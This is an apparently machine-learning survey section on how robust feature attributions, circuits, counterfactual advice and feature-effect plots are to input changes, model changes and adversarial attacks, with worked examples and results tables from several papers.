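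Researchers call such an explanation distance-restricted because its guarantee holds only within the radius δ. It is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee, and minimum if no other explanation has fewer features. In the two-feature model at (1, 1), with an $L_\infty$ radius of 0.6, if neither feature is fixed, both can fall to 0.4, which changes the answer to "no". Fixing $x_1$ at 1 prevents this change.

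If δ is large enough for every feature to take any valid value, including zero, an abductive explanation is also stable and consistent, because hiding features is then one of the changes it covers. With a small δ, it may be neither. A stable and consistent explanation also may not be abductive. For example, if a model outputs "no" only when $x_2$ is between 0.4 and 0.6, revealing or hiding an $x_2$ of 1 never changes the output, but moving it to 0.5 does.

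The usual way to find a minimal explanation starts with all features fixed and frees them one at a time. After each step, a verifier, a program that proves properties of neural networks, checks that the prediction still can't change. These checks are slow, and the result depends on the order in which features are freed. Testing each feature separately and freeing all that pass would be faster, but it can fail to guarantee the prediction. In the two-feature model, each feature passes on its own, but freeing both allows the prediction to change to "no".

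*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once by adding up how much each could weaken the prediction. For every rival class, a program computes a linear upper bound on the rival's score minus the predicted class's score. From this bound it derives how far the rival currently trails and the most that freeing each feature could narrow that gap.

| | Deficit | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
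|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival class A | 10 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Rival class B | 20 | 8 | 4 | 3 |

In this example from the paper's appendix, freeing feature 3 uses up at most 30% of either deficit, freeing feature 1 at most 40%, and freeing feature 2 at most 70%. The method starts by freeing the features that use up the smallest share. Freeing features 3 and 1 reduces the two deficits by at most 5 and 11, so the prediction is still guaranteed. Freeing feature 2 as well could bring the first reduction to 12, which exceeds the deficit of 10, so feature 2 stays fixed and is the explanation.

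The bounds are loose when every feature can vary at once, so FAME also computes them assuming that only $m$ features vary. It frees the features it can, then repeats the calculation with those features allowed to vary as well. The resulting explanation is minimal only relative to these bounds, since a more precise verifier might free more features. To make it truly minimal, Boumazouza and colleagues finish with VERIX+, an earlier method that uses an exact verifier.

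They compared the methods on handwritten digits with δ = 0.05 and on traffic signs with δ = 0.01. The table gives the average number of fixed features and the average time per image.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 in 14 s | 225 in 9 s | 224 in 14 s |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 in 57 s | 122 in 6 s | 114 in 34 s |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 in 56 s | 333 in 5 s | 333 in 9 s |
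| Signs, convolutional | 338 in 185 s | 322 in 7 s | 322 in 138 s |

FAME was faster on all four networks. Boumazouza and colleagues write that its explanations were also consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected network for signs. All four networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each.

The largest network was ResNet-2B, which has two residual blocks and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. With δ = 2/255, the exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated refinement took about 32 minutes per image on a data-centre graphics card and freed 476 of the 1,024 pixels on average. The reported average for the complete procedure is only 241, which is puzzling because the extra steps can only free more pixels. With either figure, the explanation contains more than half of the image, so it does little to show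 which pixels matter.

### Guarantees for circuits

The same question applies to circuits, which are made of parts of the network instead of input features. A circuit is a good explanation only if it gives nearly the same output as the full network when the activity of the remaining components is replaced. Researchers usually replace that activity with zeros or averages and test the result on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines two guarantees that testing on samples can't provide.

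A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within a tolerance τ of the full network's output for every input within δ of the given examples, with the remaining components held at constant values. It is patching-robust if its output on each example stays within τ of the full network's output for every pattern of activity that the remaining components could produce on inputs from a continuous region. If the network's two highest class scores are more than 2τ apart, the circuit must predict the same class as the network.

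To check either property, Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one network and use a standard verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs. They start from the whole network and go through its components one at a time, removing each only if the verifier confirms that the guarantee holds without it. The table compares the input-robust circuits with those from a search that checks only sampled inputs. TaxiNet is a collection of images taken from taxiing aircraft.

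| Data set | Size of sampled circuit | Share of sampled circuits that are robust | Size of verified circuit | Time for verified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 filters | 46.5% | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 neurons | 19.2% | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 filters | 27.6% | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 filters | 9.5% | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

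The sampled search took less than a second. All verified circuits are robust by construction, but few of the sampled circuits were robust, and the guarantee required few extra components. For patching, between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust, and the verified circuits were about the same size. All these networks are small vision models, because verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art ones. The certified circuits in GPT-2 Small described earlier have a different guarantee, which concerns edits to the example set.

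Several circuits can meet the same guarantee. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six components:

$$v_1 = x_2,\quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1,\quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad v_6 = 0$$

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network combines all six components with ⊕, and the result always equals $x_2$. The circuit $\{v_1\}$ computes $x_2$ exactly. So does $\{v_2, v_4\}$, though neither $v_2$ nor $v_4$ does so alone. The two circuits share no components and suggest different accounts of how the network works.

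### A guaranteed prediction with an unstable explanation

Features can be interchangeable in the same way. In the "$x_1$ or $x_2$" model at (1, 1), both $\{x_1\}$ and $\{x_2\}$ are stable selections and minimal abductive explanations. A method could return the first for one request and the second for the next, and both would satisfy the definitions. Written as scores, they are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart and share no top feature.

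When several explanations each guarantee the same prediction, whoever chooses between them can leave out something the user needs to know. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has a low income or lives in a certain district. For an applicant who meets both conditions, "low income" is a correct explanation that fully guarantees the refusal, and the lender can give it every time without mentioning the district.

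A fixed rule for choosing between the two doesn't make the explanation stable. With δ = 0.6, the only minimal explanation at (1, 0.2) is $\{x_1\}$, because fixing $x_2$ would still let $x_1$ fall to 0.4. At (0.2, 1), the only one is $\{x_2\}$. As the input moves gradually from (1, 0.2) to (1, 1) and then to (0.2, 1), the answer stays "yes", and every minimal explanation along the way is either $\{x_1\}$ or $\{x_2\}$. Any method that always returns a minimal explanation must switch from one to the other somewhere on this path, so it gives different explanations for two inputs that are arbitrarily close. This violates even local same-class similarity, the weakest of the twelve definitions, for every ε below 1.41. The only selection that guarantees the prediction along the whole path is $\{x_1, x_2\}$, which is the entire input.

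An explanation that never changes can also fail to fix the prediction. Take a model with three features between 0 and 1 that answers "yes" if

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 > 5$$

The gradient of this score is (3, 2, 2) at every input, so it meets the equality constraint for all pairs, and $x_1$ is always the most important feature. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 7 and the answer is "yes". If $x_1$ stays fixed and the other two features fall by 0.6, the score drops to 4.6 and the answer becomes "no". Fixing $x_2$ as well keeps the score at 5.8 or more, but the gradient doesn't show that two features must be fixed.

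## Robustness when the model changes

The definitions and certificates so far hold the model fixed. But developers retrain and replace their models, and an attacker with access to a model can alter it. A definition for this case requires that if two models agree, their explanations for the same input are similar.

Let $F$ and $F'$ be the predictions of the two models, $h$ and $h'$ the attributions that one explanation method computes for them, and $y$ the true class. "Agree" can mean either of two things for inputs drawn from real data:

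- Agreement in accuracy: $|\Pr[F(x) = y] - \Pr[F'(x) = y]| \le \alpha$
- Agreement in predictions: $\Pr[F(x) \ne F'(x)] \le \alpha$

In both versions, the definition then requires $d_E(h(x), h'(x)) \le \varepsilon$ for every real input $x$.

Models that agree in their predictions also agree in accuracy, because their accuracies can differ only through inputs on which their predictions differ. But models can agree in accuracy without agreeing in their predictions. For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time can make their mistakes on different inputs and so disagree on 20% of all inputs. The accuracy version is therefore the stronger requirement, because it covers more pairs of models.

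Both versions can conflict with faithfulness. Suppose every horse photograph in the data carries a watermark, and one classifier recognises the horse while another recognises the watermark. They agree on every photograph, but faithful explanations of the two must differ.

### Why agreement on real data is not enough

For plain gradients, agreement in predictions guarantees very little, even if it holds for every possible input. Take two models that answer "yes" when their score is positive:

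$$s(x) = x_1 \qquad s'(x) = x_1 e^{x_2 - x_1}$$

Both models output "yes" exactly when $x_1$ is positive. At (1, 1), both have a score of 1, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Requiring the scores to be close doesn't guarantee close gradients either. Adding $0.001\sin(1000\,x_2)$ to a score changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its gradient by as much as 1. To guarantee equal gradients, the scores would have to be exactly equal at every possible input, which nobody can test because test sets contain only real data.

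Models can agree on all real data and still have different gradients, because there are many directions in which the data never vary. Suppose two thermometers in the same room always give equal readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$. A model with the score $x_1$ and a model with the score $x_2$ then give the same output on all real data. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so explaining the scores by these gradients credits only the first thermometer for the first model and only the second thermometer for the second. A gradient entry measures how the score changes when one reading changes and the other stays the same, which never happens in the data.

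Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved a general version of this result. They assume that real inputs, each a list of $d$ numbers, lie on a smooth surface with only $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is much smaller than $d$. For any model with bounded derivatives and any target explanation $h^t$, there is then a second model that has exactly the same score everywhere on the surface and whose gradient $h'$ satisfies

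$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(h'_i(x) - h^t_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{m}{d}$$

at every real input. The result assumes a scale on which no entry of the original gradient or the target is larger than 0.5 in size.

We can see why by choosing coordinates so that the first $m$ run along the surface and the others lead away from it. The scores on the surface fix the slope in the first $m$ directions, where each squared error is at most 1, but not in the other $d - m$, so the second model can match the target exactly in those. The mean squared error over all $d$ directions is therefore at most $m/d$. The hard part of the proof is showing that a smooth model with these slopes always exists. Anders and colleagues prove similar results for the gradient multiplied by the input and for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

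The bound guarantees less for targets that are mostly blank. Suppose images of 784 pixels vary in 15 directions, which gives a bound of 0.019. If the target marks 1% of the pixels with 0.5 and the rest with 0, a blank heatmap would have an error of only 0.0025, which is within the bound. So the bound alone doesn't guarantee that the second model's heatmap would visibly resemble this target. But researchers have altered real models to give misleading explanations, and in tests by Anders and colleagues the alterations changed accuracy by only about 0.2%.

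The theorem also matters when nobody is attacking the model. Training doesn't determine the model's slopes in directions that lead away from the data, so Anders and colleagues regard these slopes as essentially random and attribute some of the noise in gradient heatmaps to them. Two ordinary training runs can therefore produce models with nearly the same outputs but different heatmaps.

### Keeping only the directions in which data vary

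As a remedy, Anders and colleagues propose the tangent space projection mentioned earlier, which removes the part of an explanation that points away from the data. If two models have the same score everywhere on the surface, they also have the same slope in every direction along it, so their projected gradients are equal. In the thermometer example, the data vary only along the direction (1, 1), and projecting either gradient onto it gives (0.5, 0.5).

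This guarantee requires the scores, not just the predicted classes, to be equal on the whole surface. That includes the points between the test inputs, so a successful test on real data is not enough. If the scores are only close, small, rapid variations along the surface can still change the projected gradient a great deal.

One must also estimate the directions in which the surface runs at each input. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, two collections of small greyscale images, Anders and colleagues fitted a plane through each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. The photographs in CIFAR-10 were too sparse for this, so the researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them, and took the directions from it. This took about 48 hours on four graphics cards, and they describe the same task for ImageNet as expensive and challenging.

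In their tests, projection made the explanations of the original and altered models look alike. It was also considerably more robust than the plain methods when they altered models specifically to change the projected explanations.

However, projection makes the explanations somewhat less faithful. The projected explanation (0.5, 0.5) assigns equal importance to both thermometers, although each model uses only one. If the first thermometer breaks, the model that uses it fails and the other keeps working, but the projected explanations don't show this difference.

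### Limits for methods that remove features

SHAP, RISE and other methods that remove features use the model's scores rather than its gradients, so a small change in the scores changes their attributions only slightly. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives bounds on how much these attributions can change when the input or the model changes.

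Since most models need a value for every feature, removing a feature means filling in other values and averaging the scores. Lin and colleagues consider three ways to choose these values. The baseline approach uses fixed values, such as zeros. The marginal approach draws values from the data regardless of the remaining features. The conditional approach draws only values that occur together with the remaining features, so the completed inputs look like real data.

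Their limits have the form

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\|_2 \le c\,G\,\|x - x'\|_2 \qquad \|h(x) - h'(x)\|_2 \le c\,\Delta$$

The left one compares two inputs and the right one compares two models. The factor $c$ depends on how the method combines the scores. It is $2\sqrt{d}$ for Shapley values and for leaving out one feature at a time, and $\sqrt{d}$ for RISE, where $d$ is the number of features. The other two factors depend on how the method fills in values:

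| Filled-in values | $G$ | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline or marginal | $L$ | Largest gap between the two models' scores at any possible input |
| Conditional | $L + 2BM$ | Largest gap between the two models' scores on real data |

$L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the model's score, and $B$ is the score's largest absolute value. $M$ measures how quickly the likely values of the removed features change as the remaining features change. With a baseline of zeros, the limit for input changes matches that of Khan and colleagues.

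The limit for model changes has a similar proof, because if the scores of two models never differ by more than Δ, neither do their averages over filled-in values. For Shapley values with Δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.09 for 20 features and 0.28 for an image divided into 196 patches.

Banzhaf values, which average a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight, allow a much tighter limit. Lin and colleagues give them the same $c$ as Shapley values, but also calculate how much each method can amplify errors when their size is measured as the square root of the sum of their squares. For Banzhaf values, this amplification is at most $2/2^{d/2}$. There are $2^d$ subsets, so errors of at most $\Delta$ in each have a total size of at most $2^{d/2}\Delta$. Multiplying the two gives a limit of $2\Delta$, however many features there are. With 20 features and a gap of 0.01, the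 limit drops from 0.09 to 0.02.

The conditional approach makes these methods give both models the same attributions, as projection does for gradients. Removing one thermometer's reading changes nothing, because it can be inferred from the other, so Shapley values divide the credit equally between the two thermometers for both models. With a baseline of zeros, each model's credit goes entirely to the thermometer it uses.

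But the same choice makes explanations less robust to input changes, through the term $2BM$. If the features are independent, $M$ is 0. For two standardised normal features, Lin and colleagues' formula gives $M = 0.58$ at a correlation of 0.5 and $M = 5$ at a correlation of 0.99. For the two thermometers, no finite $M$ exists. If $L$ and $B$ are both 1, $G$ rises from 1 for independent features to about 11 at a correlation of 0.99.

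The conditional approach also assumes that someone can draw realistic values exactly, and in practice they have to estimate them. Let $Q$ be the probability that a completed input lies in the region where the two models agree to within Δ. The averages can then differ by as much as

$$\Delta\,Q + 2B\,(1 - Q)$$

With scores between −1 and 1 and Δ = 0.01, this limit is 0.03 if 99% of the completed inputs lie in that region, but 1.80 if only 10% do. Two such scores can never differ by more than 2, so a limit of 1.80 is nearly useless.

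Lin and colleagues acknowledge that all these limits are conservative, because they rely on the model's worst behaviour anywhere. A small difference between explanations also isn't always desirable, since an explanation should change when the model loses what it has learned. When Lin and colleagues replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, attributions from removal-based methods lost their resemblance to the originals faster than those from Integrated Gradients, so removal-based methods did better on this test.

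### Limits for feature-effect plots

Analysts also use explanations that describe a model's behaviour over a whole data set. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations*, derived limits for three kinds of plot, each of which shows how the score depends on one feature:

- Partial dependence sets the feature to a given value in every data record and averages the scores.
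- Conditional dependence averages the scores only over records in which the feature is close to that value.
- Accumulated local effects average the score's slope in that feature over similar records, then add up these slopes from the feature's lowest value to the given one.

These plots depend on the data as well as the model, so they can change even if the model doesn't. Suppose a model gives 1 if $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign and 0 otherwise. For a positive $x_1$, partial dependence is the share of records with a positive $x_2$. The plot shows 0.5 if $x_2$ is spread evenly from −1 to 1, and 0.75 if it is spread evenly from −1 to 3.

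The table gives the largest possible change at one point of each plot. $V$ is the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features, which runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). $V_c$ is the same measure restricted to records with a given value of the plotted feature. $r$ is the distance from that feature's lowest value.

| Plot | Limit when the data change | Limit when the model changes |
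|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $2BV$ | Largest gap between scores at any possible input |
| Conditional dependence | $2BV_c$ | Largest gap between scores on real data |
| Accumulated local effects | $2Lr$ times the largest $V_c$ at any value | $r$ times the largest gap between slopes on real data |

In the example with signs, $V$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 1, so the limit is 1, while the actual change is 0.25. For scores between 0 and 1, the limit can be halved, because subtracting 0.5 from every score reduces $B$ to 0.5 without affecting the change. If a developer retrains on new data and redraws the plot from those data, the limits for the new model and the new data add up.

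The limit for accumulated local effects grows with $r$ because errors accumulate along the plot. It also depends on slopes, which the scores on real data don't determine. In the thermometer example, the plot for the first thermometer rises steadily for the model that uses it and stays flat for the other, although the two models agree on all real data.

In experiments by Baniecki and colleagues, partial dependence was on average more robust to altered data than conditional dependence. For a network that predicts diabetes, a search for harmful changes to the data found ones that drastically altered the plots in most cases. When the researchers added random noise to the weights of networks for six data sets, accumulated local effects changed far less than the other two plots. They count this as a failed test for accumulated local effects, because the noise had changed the models drastically.

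### Advice that survives retraining

Retraining matters most to people who act on an explanation. A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change to their input would alter the decision. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a lender that rejects an applicant with an income of £50,000 and explains that an income of £55,000 would have led to approval. If the lender retrains the model before the applicant earns that much, the new model may reject the application even at £55,000.

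The requirement here is that the old advice still works. It doesn't matter whether the new model would produce similar advice. Let $x'$ be the recommended input, and let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be the parameters of the present model $F$ and a changed model $F'$. The survey by Jiang and colleagues calls the advice Δ-robust if

$$F'(x') = F(x') \quad\text{for every } F' \text{ with } \|\theta' - \theta\|_p \le \rho$$

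where ρ is a fixed distance between models.

For a linear model, this can be worked out by hand. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a positive score $2x_1 + x_2 - 4$. An applicant at (1, 1) has a score of −1, and raising $x_1$ to just above 1.5 is enough for approval. If each of the three parameters may change by up to 0.1, the score can fall by up to $0.1(x_1 + x_2 + 1)$. Approval is then guaranteed only if the applicant raises $x_1$ above 1.68, an increase over a third larger than the original one.

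For neural networks, some methods replace each parameter with a range and calculate the possible scores, much as Wicker and colleagues' interval method does with inputs. Others sample changed models. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) runs one such method, APΔS, with 1,378 sampled models per test. If the advice works for all of them, one can be 99.9% confident that it works for at least 99.5% of the models in the assumed range.

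Parameter distance is a poor guide to what retraining does. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged but may move its parameters a long way. The distance isn't defined if the new model has a different architecture. On a breast cancer data set, Kostrzewa and Zięba found that small updates to a network moved no parameter by more than about 0.008, while models trained from new starting points on resampled data differed from the original network by 0.62 to 0.71. When they set ρ that high in a small test, APΔS found no advice for anyone.

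Their main experiment tested the same advice on many changed models. It used four tabular data sets, trained five networks on each, and made 25 changed models per network for each of eight kinds of change. Small random changes to the parameters altered 0.95% of predictions on average, compared with 4.9% for retraining on resampled data and 4.6% for retraining from a new starting point. Parameter certificates therefore cover the mildest of the eight kinds of change.

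On the breast cancer data, advice from APΔS remained valid for 94% of the models with small parameter changes but for only 11% of those retrained from a new starting point. This is consistent with its certificates, which don't cover retraining. The next table averages over all eight kinds of change. Distance is the average change per feature, in units of the feature's typical spread. The Wachter method looks for nearby advice with no protection against model changes, RNCE certifies against small parameter changes, and RobX looks for inputs whose neighbours also have high, steady scores.

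| Method | Breast cancer: still valid | Distance | Home loans: still valid | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | 67.8% | 1.16 | 52.1% | 0.44 |
| APΔS | 58.5% | 0.69 | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| RNCE | 98.5% | 1.57 | 99.2% | 0.95 |
| RobX, balanced | 99.9% | 1.92 | 100.0% | 0.96 |
| RobX, strict | 100.0% | 2.62 | 100.0% | 1.37 |

The most durable advice generally required the largest changes, although on home loans APΔS advice was more durable than the Wachter method's and required a smaller change. RNCE also did well under retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to how they retrained the models, not to the certificate. The percentages count only advice that worked for the original model. APΔS returned no advice for about 10% of the breast cancer cases, so only 53% of all requests produced advice that still worked after the model changed.

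Other recent methods describe the possible future models by their outputs instead of their parameters. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) requires a minimum average probability of the desired decision across an ensemble of models. Models can disagree even when this average is high. If the minimum is 0.8 and approval requires a probability of at least 0.5, up to 40% of the models could reject the applicant. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require low variance as well as high confidence, which limits this disagreement. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes further guarantees that cover the randomness of retraining or shifts in the population. Each guarantee holds only if the next model comes from the assumed range.

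### Why an input certificate doesn't cover an altered model

A certificate for the explanation of an ordinary image covers only inputs within a small radius δ of that image, so it does not rule out the backdoor attacks described earlier.

Suppose the trigger is a visible patch of 10 by 10 pixels in a colour photograph, and that it changes each of the patch's 300 colour values by 0.5. The $L_2$ distance between the original and patched photographs is then $0.5\sqrt{300}$, or about 8.7. The largest certified radius for photographs in the earlier comparison was 0.22, about a fortieth of that distance. The altered model can therefore have a valid certificate for every ordinary photograph and still give a completely different explanation when the patch is present.

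A certificate for the photograph with the patch doesn't help either. Every image within 0.22 of that photograph contains almost the same patch, so the certificate would only show that the misleading explanation is stable.

An unrestricted Lipschitz limit covers the patch because it applies to all pairs of inputs. But it allows the explanation to change by up to 8.7 times K, and two attributions of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the limit rules something out only if K is below 0.23. Noppel accordingly confines his definitions to changes made to the input once the model is in use, and notes that an attacker can benefit from altering the model beforehand.

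## What each definition protects against, and at what cost

The definition a defender needs against changes to the input depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker has to keep the prediction, a definition restricted to inputs with the same predicted class as the original is strong enough, because it covers every input the attacker can use. It covers none of the inputs available to an attacker who wants to change the prediction.

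### Matching definitions to attack goals

The table compares local same-class similarity with local similarity for an attacker who moves the input by at most δ. "Limited" means the explanation can move by at most ε, so the attack fails if the attacker needs a larger change. The local Lipschitz limit gives the same results with Kδ in place of ε.

| Attacker's goal | Local same-class similarity | Local similarity |
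|---|---|---|
| Prediction-only | No protection | No protection |
| Explanation-only | Limited only while the class stays the same | Limited |
| Prediction-preserving | Limited | Limited |
| Dual | No protection | Change in the explanation limited, change in the prediction not |
| Explanation-preserving | No protection | Helps the attacker |

Noppel discusses the last three goals, and the first two rows follow from the definitions.

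Under local similarity, a dual attack can't move the explanation far, but it can still change the class. The user then sees a wrong label with an ordinary-looking heatmap, which is what an explanation-preserving attacker wants. If ε is small, every successful attack on the prediction within δ also preserves the explanation, so the attacker doesn't need to know which explanation method the user runs.

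The same-class definitions neither hinder an explanation-preserving attacker nor guarantee that the attack succeeds, because they place no limit on the explanation once the class has changed. Noppel therefore goes too far in writing that a defender who implements any of the definitions supports such an attacker.

### The defender's dilemma

Each attempt to close one of these gaps opens another:

1. The defender expects prediction-preserving attacks and adopts local same-class similarity. An attacker who also changes the class can then produce any explanation at all.
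2. To prevent this, the defender drops the same-class restriction. The explanation now stays within ε of the original even when the class changes, which hides the attack on the prediction.
3. To expose that attack, the defender requires the explanation to change by at least some amount κ whenever the class changes:

$$d_E(h(x), h(x')) \ge \kappa \quad\text{if } F(x) \ne F(x')$$

4. A dual attacker who will accept any different explanation now gets one just by changing the class.

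The defender can't satisfy both local similarity and the new rule if κ is larger than ε and some two inputs within δ of each other have different classes. The new rule is also incompatible with a Lipschitz limit for any K, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close, yet their explanations would have to differ by κ.

Noppel notes that the rule benefits an untargeted dual attacker. A defender can still hinder a targeted one by also limiting how far the explanation may move. If the explanation must move by at least 0.3 but no more than 0.5 when the class changes, an attacker whose target is 1.2 away from the original explanation can get no closer than 0.7 to that target.

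A more practical weakness of the rule is that the user normally sees only the altered image and its heatmap, and so cannot notice that the heatmap differs by 0.3 from the original. In the earlier example of a dog and a cat, the signed difference between the two class scores reverses completely at the boundary, which is the largest change possible, yet both heatmaps look normal. To warn the user, a rule must constrain what the heatmap shows after an attack, not only its distance from the original.

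### When the prediction is robust too

Prediction-only, explanation-preserving and dual attacks all need to change the class, so they fail around any input $x$ for which

$$F(x') = F(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ within } \delta \text{ of } x$$

All inputs near such an input have the same class, so local similarity and local same-class similarity are the same condition there. The dilemma disappears because the remaining attacks can change only the explanation, and local same-class similarity limits these attacks.

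The defender still has to establish both properties, since neither a robust prediction nor a stable explanation implies the other. For example, a model might answer "yes" when the score $x_1 + 0.001\sin(1000\,x_2)$ is positive. At (1, 0), the answer stays "yes" for every change up to 0.5, but moving $x_2$ by about 0.003 turns the gradient by a right angle, from (1, 1) to (1, −1). If the score is just $x_1$, the gradient is (1, 0) everywhere, but a tiny change can flip the answer when $x_1$ is close to zero.

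No classifier with two or more classes on a connected input space can be robust at every input, because some inputs always lie within δ of a class boundary. A user can instead check the image that arrives. If the predicted class is constant within δ of that image, the original image must have the same predicted class, because it is at most δ away. An attacker can still alter an image so that the check fails. The check is certain to succeed for every image the attacker could send only if the prediction is constant within 2δ of the original.

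### Adversarial training

The standard way to make predictions more robust is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model during training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training*, a working paper submitted for publication, examined whether this also protects explanations. They compared nine defences:

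- PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are ordinary adversarial training and ignore explanations. PGD-AT trains directly on attacked images. TRADES trains on clean images and penalises any difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked versions. MART trains on attacked images and adds a similar penalty, with more weight on images that the model finds hard.
- X-PGD-AT, X-TRADES and X-MART extend these methods to explanations. They train on attacks that take the explanation into account, and they penalise explanations that move under attack or drift away from those of the original model.
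- RAR also penalises explanations that move under attack, but makes no comparison with the original model.
- ATEX and CRC train on milder changes in place of worst-case attacks. ATEX moves the image at right angles to the gradient, and CRC adds random noise.

All the tests used Grad-CAM explanations of ResNet20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Hahnemann and colleagues tuned the attacks separately to each defended model and let them change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The attacks covered every goal except explanation-only. Dual attacks worked badly at first because pushing the model as far as possible towards a wrong answer overwhelmed the part of the attack aimed at the explanation. Aiming for the most likely wrong class instead raised the share of successfully forged heatmaps from 23% to 99%.

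The targeted attacks aimed to produce a heatmap of a square. Seven people judged sample heatmaps to set how close to that target a heatmap must be to count as forged. The table gives averages over three models. The explanation-aware methods and RAR trained a separate model for each attack goal, so their accuracy on clean images varies by goal.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (prediction-preserving) | Forged heatmaps (prediction-preserving) | Clean accuracy (dual) | Accuracy under attack (dual) | Forged heatmaps (dual) | Seconds per training epoch |
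|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | – |
| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 35.1% | 0.1% | 91 |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 96 |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 74.6% | 38.0% | 0.1% | 95 |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 26.0% | 0.5% | 607 |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 29.2% | 0.0% | 589 |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 29.5% | 0.0% | 606 |
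| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 82.1% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 612 |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 87.8% | 3.7% | 22.2% | 757 |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 1.3% | 31.1% | 120 |

Ordinary adversarial training almost eliminated forged heatmaps, although the models were never trained on attacks against explanations. Several specialised defences did much worse. X-PGD-AT and RAR gave practically no protection against prediction-preserving attacks, and ATEX and CRC left almost every prediction open to dual attacks. Hahnemann and colleagues conclude that ordinary adversarial training is better than specialised defences.

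X-TRADES is an exception to that conclusion. Against prediction-preserving attacks, it kept forged heatmaps as rare as TRADES did but lost 3.8 percentage points of clean accuracy instead of 12.1. This is also less than the loss of 5 to 22 points that the paper's abstract gives for all techniques. (The largest loss was 22.3 points, for X-PGD-AT and RAR trained against prediction-only attacks.)

However, as expected from a same-class definition, this X-TRADES model's accuracy fell to 3.0% under a dual attack with the same target. Training against dual attacks carried over much better to prediction-preserving forgeries. X-PGD-AT trained this way let through only 1.3% of those forgeries, compared with 99.9% when it was trained against the forgeries themselves.

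Defenders apparently don't need to guess the attacker's target. Hahnemann and colleagues trained models to resist forged heatmaps that mark only the left or right half of the image, then attacked them with the opposite half as the target. At most 1% of the forgeries succeeded.

The next table covers the remaining attacks. The change in the heatmap is the mean squared difference between the heatmaps of the clean and attacked images.

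| Defence | Accuracy, prediction-only attack | Accuracy, explanation-preserving attack | Heatmap change, untargeted prediction-preserving attack | Heatmap change, untargeted dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 0.0% | 0.329 | 0.337 |
| PGD-AT | 45.5% | 35.0% | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| TRADES | 41.2% | 31.2% | 0.023 | 0.029 |
| MART | 49.1% | 38.0% | 0.017 | 0.021 |
| X-PGD-AT | 41.0% | 36.7% | 0.303 | 0.042 |
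| X-TRADES | 32.8% | 31.8% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| X-MART | 47.5% | 38.2% | 0.098 | 0.019 |
| RAR | 40.9% | 34.3% | 0.294 | 0.033 |
| ATEX | 10.6% | 2.6% | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| CRC | 9.9% | 1.3% | 0.175 | 0.219 |

An attacker who ignores the explanation can do everything that an explanation-preserving attacker can, so the strongest prediction-only attack would lower accuracy at least as much. The reported accuracies under the prediction-only attack are higher for every defence, which suggests that the attack used was weaker. The explanation-preserving column therefore better indicates how many predictions are robust. Even for the best defence, at most about 38% of the test images had a prediction that was both correct and robust at this radius, so robust predictions resolve the dilemma for only a minority of images.

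The comparison may also be unfair to the dedicated defences. Hahnemann and colleagues acknowledge that, for prediction-preserving attacks, they found good training settings only for X-TRADES. RAR was designed for Integrated Gradients, and ATEX and CRC ran with settings published for other explanation methods.

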